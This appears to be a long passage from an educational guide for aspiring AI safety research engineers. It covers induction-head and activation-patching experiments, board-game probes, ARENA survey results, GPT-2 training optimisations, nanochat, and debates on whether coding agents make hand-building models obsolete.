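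Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps the original model code from Hugging Face and covers more than 50 architectures. It also splits the single matrix GPT-2 uses for queries, keys and values into three. Many tutorials still use the older loading call, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, which works throughout version 3 but will disappear in the next major version.

The older call also simplified the weights by default, for example by folding layer normalisation's learned gains into neighbouring matrices. The new call leaves the weights as published, so a learner who follows an old tutorial with it may get different internal numbers until they switch on compatibility mode.

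The TransformerLens library doesn't require having written a GPT, but it is easy to use badly without that experience. In *Transformer Lens*, a learner who built a transformer to prepare for the library found this very useful. Much of the learner's unexpected trouble came from Python packages and environments, which neither Karpathy's videos nor an explainer would have helped with.

### Finding a head that copies

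A good first experiment looks for an induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern it has already seen. Suppose the text is "q f x d q f". An induction head at the second "f" looks back to the "x" that followed the first "f" and raises the probability of "x" coming next. In small models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this to two heads working together:

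1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position. The residual stream at "x" now records that "f" came before it.
2. At the second "f", the induction head's query matches that record, so it puts most of its weight on "x" and copies it.

The second step needs the result of the first, so a one-layer model such as microgpt can't do this. A suitable model has two layers of 12 attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. It's best to download one that is already trained. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the ability to use earlier text improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, as induction heads formed, whereas lecture seven trains on about a megabyte of Shakespeare.

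The test text is 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. With random tokens, the model can't guess the next one from its knowledge of English, so it can do well on the second copy only by looking at the first. With `model` as the two-layer model, loaded in TransformerLens:

```python
start = torch.full((8, 1), model.tokenizer.bos_token_id)
half = torch.randint(1000, 40000, (8, 50))
tokens = torch.cat([start, half, half], dim=1)               # 8 × 101

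logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.1.attn.hook_pattern"]                # 8 × 12 × 101 × 101
scores = pattern.diagonal(-49, 2, 3)[..., 2:].mean((0, 2))   # one per head
best = scores.argmax()
```

Most mistakes involve the −49. The previous copy of the current token is 50 places back, and the token after it is 49 places back. A course page from the Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, describes the head as attending to "previous tokens that were followed by the current one". Taken literally, that means the token 51 places back, and a learner who measured attention to that token would probably conclude that the model has no induction heads.

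A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.013, so an induction head should stand out. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of score on larger models. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

A high score shows only where a head looks. To find out whether the model depends on it, the learner switches it off and measures the loss on each copy separately:

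```python
def loss_by_copy(logits):
    logp = logits.log_softmax(-1)[:, :-1]
    loss = -logp.gather(-1, tokens[:, 1:, None]).squeeze(-1)  # 8 × 100
    return loss[:, :50].mean(), loss[:, 51:].mean()

def switch_off(z, hook):
    z[:, :, best] = 0
    return z

off = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.1.attn.hook_z", switch_off)])
print(loss_by_copy(logits), loss_by_copy(off))
```

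The function leaves out the first token of the second copy because nothing before it indicates that a repeat is about to start. The tokens in the first copy are drawn at random from 39,000 possibilities, so no model can have an expected average loss below ln 39,000, or about 10.6. A model trained on ordinary text will do worse because it assigns higher probability to tokens that are likely in ordinary text.

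Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss is 12 on the first copy and 3 on the second, and that switching off the head raises the second to 9. Repetition lowered the loss by 9 points with the head on, but by only 3 with it off. The loss on the first copy should hardly change. If it rises too, the learner has damaged the model in some more general way.

Several further checks make the result more convincing:

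- **Another head.** Switching off a different head in the same layer should do much less. If every head gives a similar rise, the experiment shows nothing special about this one.
- **The earlier head.** The learner can look for the head in the first layer that puts the most weight on the previous token, then switch it off. The induction head's score should fall, which tests the two-step explanation and not just the last step.
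- **Replacement instead of zero.** A head's output may have a large average that the rest of the model relies on, so setting it to zero can do harm unrelated to copying. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which also uses a two-layer model, replaces the output with what the heads produced on other, random sequences.
- **More ordinary tokens.** Penzai's *induction heads 2B*, a tutorial for another interpretability library, warns that tokens chosen uniformly at random tend to confuse a model trained on natural text. The Llama experiment left out the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens.

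If switching off the highest-scoring induction head changes little, the model may still use that head. Another induction head may do the same job, so the learner should also try switching off all the high-scoring heads together.

The experiment shows that a head copies in an artificial setting. Olsson and colleagues make a much larger claim, that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They rate their evidence for this as strong in small models without feed-forward layers but only medium and correlational in large ones. The later paper *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* argues that copying doesn't explain all in-context learning. Its models were trained without a reward for repeating earlier sequences, and they did 66% worse than a normal model at repetition.

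Someone who has only watched an explainer could understand the result of this experiment but would struggle to write the line with −49 in it. A person who has written a GPT should manage the code in an afternoon, but may not think to switch off another head for comparison, because Karpathy's lectures never require it.

### Patching and the residual stream

Activation patching locates information in a network. The learner runs the model on two prompts of the same length, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the Italian run with some activations copied from the French one. If copying the vector at the country's position after layer 2 makes the model answer "Paris", the information about the country was still at that position. After a later layer, copying the vector at that position may have no effect while copying the one at the last position has a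 large effect, because attention has since moved the information there.

The usual measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If the difference is 4 on the French prompt, −4 on the Italian one and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

The short patching example in TransformerLens's guide replaces the whole residual stream after layer 5, at every position. This restores 100% of the clean run's performance for any prompts, because later layers read only the residual stream. Someone who has written the two residual lines of a transformer layer can see that immediately. Without that experience, a researcher may report it as a discovery about layer 5. The patch is informative only when it covers one position or one head at a time, and the library has tools for patching each in turn.

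### Probes, directions and two board games

The best-known research of this kind with small GPTs used board games, where the researcher always knows the true state of the game. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT to predict moves in randomly generated Othello games. It learned to make legal moves without being given the rules, and the researchers could recover the board from its activations. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) is a later counterpart in chess.

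Othello-GPT was reportedly based on minGPT and Karvonen's chess models on nanoGPT, though Karvonen's paper describes standard GPTs and doesn't name the training code. The models are the kind a learner builds in lecture seven, with more layers and different data. Karvonen, working independently, trained the smaller chess model, which had 25 million parameters, in 72 hours on a single RTX 3090.

To read the board, Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square. Each probe multiplies the 512 numbers in the residual stream by a 512 × 13 matrix and applies softmax, giving a probability for an empty square and for each of the 12 kinds of piece. This is the letter-pair network from lecture two with different inputs and outputs. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in games outside its training data.

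Probes on the trained model reached 99.6%, but probes on a GPT with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess, reached about 75%. The evidence that the trained model tracks the board is therefore the gap between the two results.

Othello also shows why directions matter. Li and colleagues couldn't recover the board state with linear probes and had to use more complicated ones. Nanda and two colleagues later found that the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Suppose a direction has a value of +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so a linear probe trained to tell black from white across all turns gets contradictory signals. Linear probes worked once the researchers trained them to tell "mine" from "yours". Karvonen used the same idea, with separate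 probes for White's and Black's moves.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Karvonen therefore edited the model's internal representation of the board. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Judged against the board without that piece, 40.5% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal before the edit and 92.0% after it. The edit also made the model's representation of some other pieces less clear.

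Karvonen also estimated a direction for playing skill and added it to the model's activations. In games that started from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. He suggests that the model had treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and was predicting weak moves to match.

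Researchers have since moved on from studying what a chess network represents about the current board to how it plans, as in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). The older projects are still useful for learners to reproduce, because mistakes are easy to spot when the results can be checked against the actual board.

Using a probe requires knowing what to look for, so researchers use sparse autoencoders when they don't. The autoencoders have one wide hidden layer and learn to reproduce a model's activations while keeping most hidden units at zero, in the hope that each active unit stands for something a person can recognise. The training loop would be familiar from lecture three, but whether a unit means what its label suggests is an experimental question like those above.

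### ARENA's before-and-after survey

On the last day of ARENA's June 2026 programme, the 26 participants rated themselves again, as they had on arrival. The previous cohort, 29 people in early 2026, answered some of the same questions.

| Skill | June 2026, before and after | Early 2026, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Building a toy one-layer transformer from scratch | 6.6 → 9.2 | – |
| Circuit identification (finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour) | 4.3 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 |
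| Mechanistic interpretability overall | 3.7 → 6.3 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 → 7.0 | 4.9 → 7.4 |

On arrival, people who felt fairly comfortable building a transformer rated themselves much lower at finding circuits. This fits the table at the start of the section, where writing a GPT does not teach most of the experimental skills. The higher scores at the end suggest that a week of guided exercises can close much of the gap.

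The survey can't show how much of the gain came from ARENA, or from building transformers in particular, because it had no control group and participants spent several weeks on many other exercises. ARENA was also very selective, so a typical learner might improve less. Nobody tested whether participants could find a circuit in an unfamiliar model, and the earlier section on active learning gives reasons to be cautious about self-rated learning.

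Some of the ratings are also hard to interpret. By the end, 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves 10 out of 10 for building a transformer, so their ratings couldn't show any further progress. Some participants thought they had underrated themselves on arrival, and if they were right, they improved less than their ratings indicate. The two cohorts' average ratings for circuit identification were almost equal at the start and 0.8 points apart at the end, so the averages probably can't support fine comparisons.

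### Whether autograd matters here

Writing an autograd engine helps less with interpretability than writing a GPT does. The induction-head experiment needs no gradients, and patching needs only forward runs. Training a probe uses gradients, but PyTorch computes them.

Gradients matter more when there are too many patches to run one at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. Researchers can estimate all of them from one backward pass:

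estimated effect = gradient × (number from the first prompt − number from the second)

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a patch, just as the micrograd lecture uses a slope to estimate the effect of a nudge. Both estimates can be wrong when the slope changes over the step. Karpathy's parabola has a slope of 14 at x = 3, so the estimated rise from x = 3 to x = 4 is 14, but the true rise is 17. The error can be much worse in attention. If softmax already gives one token almost all the weight, its gradient is close to zero, and the estimate may miss a head that matters a great deal. A learner who has seen the flat parts of tanh will know to check the largest estimates and some of the small ones by running the actual patches. The micrograd lecture is enough preparation for this, and deriving batch normalization by hand doesn't add to it.

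### Building first, then stopping

Nanda argues that researchers should write a transformer because they need a detailed understanding of its parts, including what kinds of calculation it can and can't do. The patch that always restores 100% and the one-layer model that can't contain an induction head are good examples. He also warns newcomers against preparing for too long, and wants them to start running small experiments within about a month.

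These two pieces of advice are compatible if building the GPT stays a short exercise. A learner who spends a week on it gets most of what interpretability needs from Karpathy's material. Six more weeks on tokenizers, training speed and a larger model would make them better at building models, but they would still be new to choosing controls and doubting their own results. ARENA's entry ratings support the same conclusion.

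Nanda has also become more sceptical about reverse-engineering whole models, and now favours work on higher-level questions, such as why a model shows a particular unwanted behaviour. One ARENA participant asked whether the programme should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability as the industry's priorities shift. If this shift continues, knowing every matrix in an attention head will matter less than it did when Nanda and Smith wrote their guide. Experimental design will matter at least as much as it did then, because a researcher can misread a model's behaviour as easily as its weights.

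The repeated-sequence experiment is a practical test of when to stop preparing. Someone who can't write it even with the library's documentation open, because the tensor shapes confuse them, should go back to the GPT they built for a few days. If they can write it but don't know what to try next, they are ready for a small project of their own.

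## What the skills add to research engineering

The induction-head experiment runs on a trained model in seconds, so a mistake wastes little time. Research engineers also run the training jobs that produce such models, where a mistake can waste a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Karpathy's GPT-2 video is a good introduction to this work. He finishes building the model after about 82 minutes and spends most of the remaining two and a half hours making it train quickly and checking the result.

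### Making each step faster

The first version takes about a second per training step. Karpathy times it again after each change, and the video's chapter titles record the results:

| Change | Time per step |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ms |
| Multiply in TF32, which keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers | 333 ms |
| Switch most of the calculation to bfloat16, a 16-bit format | 300 ms |
| Compile the model with `torch.compile` | 130 ms |
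| Use PyTorch's fast attention routine | 96 ms |
| Pad the vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304 tokens | 93 ms |
| Use a faster version of the optimizer | 90 ms |

Lower precision can break training if used everywhere. A bfloat16 number covers the same range as a 32-bit one but has only two or three significant digits, so the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding an update of 0.001 to a bfloat16 weight of 1 therefore gives 1. Updates of about a thousandth of a weight's size are normal, so many updates would have no effect. Programs therefore keep the weights in 32 bits and convert copies to bfloat16 for the multiplications, which is called mixed precision. The older float16 format has more digits but a narrower range, so small gradients become zero. To prevent this, programs multiply the loss by a large number before backpropagating and divide the gradients by it afterwards.

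Without compilation, Python sends operations one at a time to the processor, which reads from and writes to its main memory each time. `torch.compile` analyses the model in advance and merges operations to avoid many of these reads and writes. In nanoGPT, it cuts a step from about 250 to 135 milliseconds, according to *reproducing gpt2*. Compiling takes about a minute, so it saves time overall only after about 520 steps. A 50-step run to look for a bug is faster without it.

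Padding the vocabulary adds 47 tokens that never occur, because processors handle multiples of large powers of two faster. In a February 2023 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy called this the most dramatic optimisation to nanoGPT so far, with a speedup of about 25%. In the table, the speedup is 3%, so an engineer has to time such tricks again on their own setup. Because Python doesn't wait for the graphics processor to finish, a program that reads the clock without first calling `torch.cuda.synchronize()` may measure only how long it took to hand over the work.

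### A batch too large for one processor

GPT-2 reproductions typically use about half a million tokens for each update, far more than one processor can hold. Gradient accumulation solves this by running several small batches, adding up their gradients, and only then updating the weights. Micrograd also adds up gradients, using `+=`, which is why they must be reset after each update, a step Karpathy forgot.

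Suppose a processor can hold 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 16,384 tokens, and takes 90 milliseconds to process them. The target is 524,288 tokens per update, and the training text has 10 billion tokens.

| | One processor | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches per update, on each processor | 524,288 / 16,384 = 32 | 4 |
| Time per update | 2.9 s | 0.36 s |
| Updates to get through the text | 19,073 | 19,073 |
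| Total time | 15.3 h | 1.9 h |

The right-hand column leaves out the time processors spend exchanging gradients. At $3 an hour per processor, one pass through the text costs about $46 either way, so extra processors mainly save time. *gpt2 124m ckpt*, one person's reproduction, took 76,292 steps to go through 10 billion tokens four times, or 19,073 steps per pass.

The core of the loop is short:

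```python
optimizer.zero_grad()
for i in range(accum):                                # 32 or 4
    x, y = loader.next_batch()
    model.require_backward_grad_sync = (i == accum - 1)
    with torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16):
        loss = model(x, y) / accum
    loss.backward()
torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_(model.parameters(), 1.0)
optimizer.step()
```

The division by `accum` is easy to forget. If two small batches give a parameter gradients of 0.3 and 0.5, one large batch would have given their average, 0.4, but accumulation without the division gives 0.8. With the plain update rule, this would effectively double the learning rate. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so it cancels a constant factor and the loss may look normal. But the second-to-last line clips the gradients, scaling them all down when their combined length exceeds 1. If they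 are 32 times too large, almost every step will exceed that limit, so clipping will no longer affect only unusual batches.

With several processors, each runs its own copy of the model on different text, and the copies average their gradients before updating. They need to do this only once per update, after the last small batch, and the `require_backward_grad_sync` line controls this. Averaging after every small batch wastes time but still gives the correct result. *Karpathy Series*, a set of notes on the video, lists this control among the topics to learn.

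A mistake in the data loader is worse. If all eight processors start reading at the same place, they compute the same gradient, and averaging the eight copies changes nothing. The run uses eight processors but has the effective batch size of one processor, with no error message and a loss that still falls. Printing the first few tokens that each processor receives would show the problem at once.

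### Learning-rate schedules and evaluation

The learning rate rises over the first steps, while Adam still has little record of recent gradients, then falls along half a cosine wave:

rate = low + ½ × (1 + cos(π × progress)) × (high − low)

where progress goes from 0 to 1. In *gpt2 124m ckpt*, the rate falls from 0.0006 to 0.00006, so it is 0.00033 at the halfway point and about 0.00014 at three-quarters. The curve depends on the planned length of the run. If a learner stops a 19,073-step run after 2,000 steps to compare two designs, the rate has hardly begun to fall, and both losses will probably be higher than in a run planned for 2,000 steps.

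Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. *nanoGPT* trains its 124-million-parameter model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's private dataset, and reaches a validation loss of about 2.85. OpenAI's own GPT-2 of that size scores 3.11 on OpenWebText, but fine-tuning (further training) on that dataset also brings it to about 2.85, so the gap mostly comes from training on the dataset. *gpt2 124m ckpt* reports a model that did worse than OpenAI's on Wikipedia text and attributes this to the different training data, which is plausible.

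Losses per token are also hard to compare between tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 2.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 3.3. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower total loss on the text, 660 against 700. nanochat avoids the problem by reporting bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 and by the number of bytes. This gives 1.01 for the first model and 0.95 for the second.

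Karpathy's video ends with HellaSwag, a test that doesn't depend on loss alone. Each question gives a short passage and four possible endings, so guessing would score 25%. The program takes the ending with the lowest average loss as the model's answer. Even this kind of test reveals little about small models. In *gpt2 124m ckpt*, both the reproduction and OpenAI's original were clearly above chance on only two of the benchmarks, HellaSwag and a set of easy science questions.

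### From nanoGPT to nanochat

nanoGPT's run takes about four days on one machine with eight A100 processors. That is far longer than the two hours calculated above, because its configuration trains on about 300 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. In November 2025, Karpathy added a notice to the *nanoGPT* page calling the program very old and deprecated and pointing readers to nanochat. It is still much quicker to read than nanochat, which had about 8,000 lines at launch, according to Willison.

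In the April 2026 version of *nanochat*, Karpathy puts the cost of training a model with GPT-2's abilities at $48, for about two hours on eight H100 processors. On spot machines, which the provider can take back at any time, it can be nearer $15. The comparison is with the largest version of GPT-2, using an average over 22 tests called CORE. OpenAI's original run in 2019 took a week and cost about $43,000, according to Karpathy's estimate quoted in Willison (2026). The same page lists about three hours for the whole script, so $72 is a safer budget.

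The record time for training a model to match GPT-2's CORE score fell from 3.04 hours in January to 2.02 in March. The biggest improvement, from 2.76 to 2.02, came from changing the training dataset, which is a useful lesson for someone who has spent weeks on architecture. But the March model beat GPT-2's score by only 0.0006, and the scores of the other record runs differ from one another by more than that, so a careful engineer would want to see the result repeated.

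nanochat also covers what happens after a model learns to continue documents. The launch version trained on about 24 GB of web text, then on 568,000 examples of conversations, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and finally on 21,400 examples chosen for fine-tuning. Another script uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. There is even a task that teaches the model to spell words and count letters, the weakness that tokenization causes.

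A learner with one processor can run the same code. It automatically switches to gradient accumulation and takes eight times as long, about 16 hours. If the processor has less than 80 GB of memory, the learner has to lower the number of sequences per small batch from 32 until the model fits.

The design makes nanochat convenient but less instructive. The user sets the number of layers, and the program works out the width, the number of heads, the learning rates and the length of training. Someone can run one script and get a chatbot without making any of the decisions this section has described. Karpathy's way of working with it teaches more. He changes something in the code, trains a 12-layer model in about five minutes on eight processors and checks whether the results improved. Each run costs about $2. A learner should first run the unchanged code three or four times to see how much the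 score varies by chance, because a gain smaller than that variation could also be due to chance.

### How much of the job this covers

Nanda warns that his curriculum, which includes writing a transformer and using the main interpretability techniques, is aimed at independent research. He thinks it is often good enough for academic labs, but that most industry labs require significantly stronger engineering skills. Engineers there work in a large, complex codebase with hundreds of other researchers, and learning to do that takes much longer. The table compares a GPT-2 or nanochat project with this kind of work.

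| Part of the job | What the project gives | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Batch sizes, precision, schedules, several processors in one machine | Jobs across many machines, hardware failures, shared queues |
| Code | Reading and changing a small program by one main author | Finding one's way around a large codebase, and changing it without breaking other people's work |
| Evaluations | Loss and ready-made benchmarks | Writing new tests of behaviour and checking that they measure the right thing |
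| Agents (models that act through tools) | nanochat's model can run Python code | Long tasks, safe containment, reading hundreds of logs |
| Experiment design | Comparing short runs | Choosing a question worth the computing time |

A learner can get some practice working on shared code by contributing to an open-source project. Karpathy accepts outside changes to nanochat, and one contributor's change of dataset set the March record. He asks contributors to disclose any part that a language model largely wrote and that they didn't write or don't fully understand.

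### The dispute over ARENA's format

ARENA's exercises leave many of the same gaps, and *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues for replacing them. Its author, a research manager at MATS writing in a personal capacity, has been a participant and a teaching assistant there. The exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and tests supplied, whereas a researcher has to decide what to run and how to set it up. The manager also points out that participants get no time to tune learning rates and similar settings, clean data, manage a cluster or choose processors.

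The proposed programme has an optional week on research engineering, covering infrastructure, estimating how much computing power a job needs, coding with AI agents and isolating risky code. Four one-week research projects follow, on interpretability, evaluations, models trained to have a particular flaw, and either a topic of the participant's choice or open-source software. Applicants would study ARENA's notebooks beforehand and pass a test on them.

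The manager also suspects that ARENA mainly helps people by signalling their ability to other programmes. Four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, went on to competitive fellowships at Anthropic, LASR Labs and MATS. The manager thinks they would probably have got in anyway, and doubts that ARENA's extra three weeks add much.

James, replying from ARENA, liked the idea of research sprints but as a separate programme. He saw the four ARBOx careers instead as evidence that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. He expected sprints to work better than ARENA for participants who already knew its material, but thought few applicants would, because people generally struggle to get through it alone. He also thought that less structured projects would need more teaching staff and that many research programmes already existed. An ARBOx organiser also wanted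 sprints as a next step. Participants had rated ARBOx 9.15 out of 10 on average for developing their technical skills. Of the 19 who answered a question about its length, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer.

This evidence doesn't settle the main disagreement, whether the people ARENA admits would learn more from four weeks of projects. The four careers could reflect good selection rather than good teaching, and the ARBOx ratings are self-reports. In unpublished work, ARENA compared applicants near its admission threshold and found that attending had an effect, but James accepts that signalling could explain it. His point about the prerequisite is stronger, because the TARA participants described earlier put their own chances of finishing the material alone below 50%, on average. Another commenter expected participants to arrive rusty and need carefully scoped projects of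 20 to 30 hours, which would resemble longer exercises.

ARENA has since moved slightly toward the manager's view. Its June 2026 round included a hackathon as well as the usual project week, and participants valued having two chances to run their own projects.

### Whether coding assistants make hand-building obsolete

sturb, a commenter who has completed both ARENA and MATS, is more sceptical of the exercises than the manager is. sturb thinks the most valuable material would fit into a week and that solving the exercises did little for later research. The hard parts of research, in this view, are judgement about what matters, experimental design and asking the right questions, while ARENA mainly teaches technical skills, which coding agents are best placed to take over. sturb also knows of many excellent interpretability researchers who never did anything like the notebooks.

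The industry now writes much of its code with AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and it measures who produced the text, so a change would still count towards Claude's share if an engineer had specified it precisely and rejected two versions before accepting the third.

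Karpathy's own practice has moved in the same direction. When he released nanochat in October 2025, he said he had written it almost entirely by hand, with autocomplete, because agents had not been helpful enough on such an unusual codebase. He later released autoresearch, in which an agent changes a small model's training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that changes found this way cut nanochat's record from 2.02 to 1.65 hours. By April 2026, Karpathy (2026) thought agents had reduced the need to share code, since people could share an idea and have an agent build it.

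This is close to the loop that a learner would practise with five-minute nanochat runs, so there is a serious case for skipping hand-building. If an agent can write the training loop and run the experiments, a learner could use the month it takes to type out backpropagation to learn which experiments to run. Nanda advises using language models for research code too, and he thinks better models explain a good deal of why his MATS participants improved so much in six months.

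The opposing argument is that somebody has to notice when an agent's work is wrong. An agent might write a data loader that gives eight processors the same text, or leave out the division in the accumulation loop, and in either case the program would still run and the loss would still fall. An agent can also write tests, but a person who doesn't know that the processors need different text has no reason to ask for a test of that. Similarly, an autoresearch agent that tries hundreds of changes against one validation score will keep some that helped only by chance, so the person in charge has to know to rerun the winners with new random initial weights and at another model size.

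Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some data on which kind of knowledge matters, drawn from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, and a session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

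| Group | Verified success |
|---|---|
| Novices in the task | 15% |
| Intermediate to expert users | 28–33% |
| Novices, in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% |
| Experts, in sessions that ran into trouble | 15% |
| People in software occupations, in sessions that produced code | 34% |
| People in other occupations, in sessions that produced code | 29% |

Software experience made a small difference, while knowing the subject roughly doubled the success rate. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to follow counted as an expert even without knowing Python. For a research engineer, much of the subject is neural networks, and knowing what loss an untrained GPT-2 should start with is like the accountant knowing the rules. Building a small GPT is one way to learn this.

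An obvious weakness of the study is that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Someone who gives precise instructions may be rated as more expert and also leave clearer evidence of success. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software, but it is still a correlation. Anthropic also sells the product, and nobody checked whether people later used the code.

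Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. This supports a short period of building by hand, enough to stop being a novice, but gives little support for months of it. The Trio experiment described earlier also supports this for the learning stage. Building by hand still seems worth a few weeks as a way of learning what to check, though it is probably obsolete as a way of producing ordinary code. No study has yet compared it with spending the same weeks on directed experiments.

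Nanda's standard for the basics is a useful compromise. He accepts plenty of coding help from a language model, because the aim is to be able to explain the core of each technique correctly.

Some employers may still test coding directly, as ARENA and many MATS streams do. In 2022, researchers at several safety organisations told an aspiring engineer that reading a recent paper and implementing it efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that good public research was the best evidence an applicant could offer. With a strong enough record, he wrote, interviews might only check for warning signs and confirm that the person could write code and run experiments. These accounts don't show how most safety organisations interview today, or whether they allow an AI assistant. Candidates should ask the recruiter, and practise both writing a small training loop unaided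 and finding the faults in one that an agent wrote.
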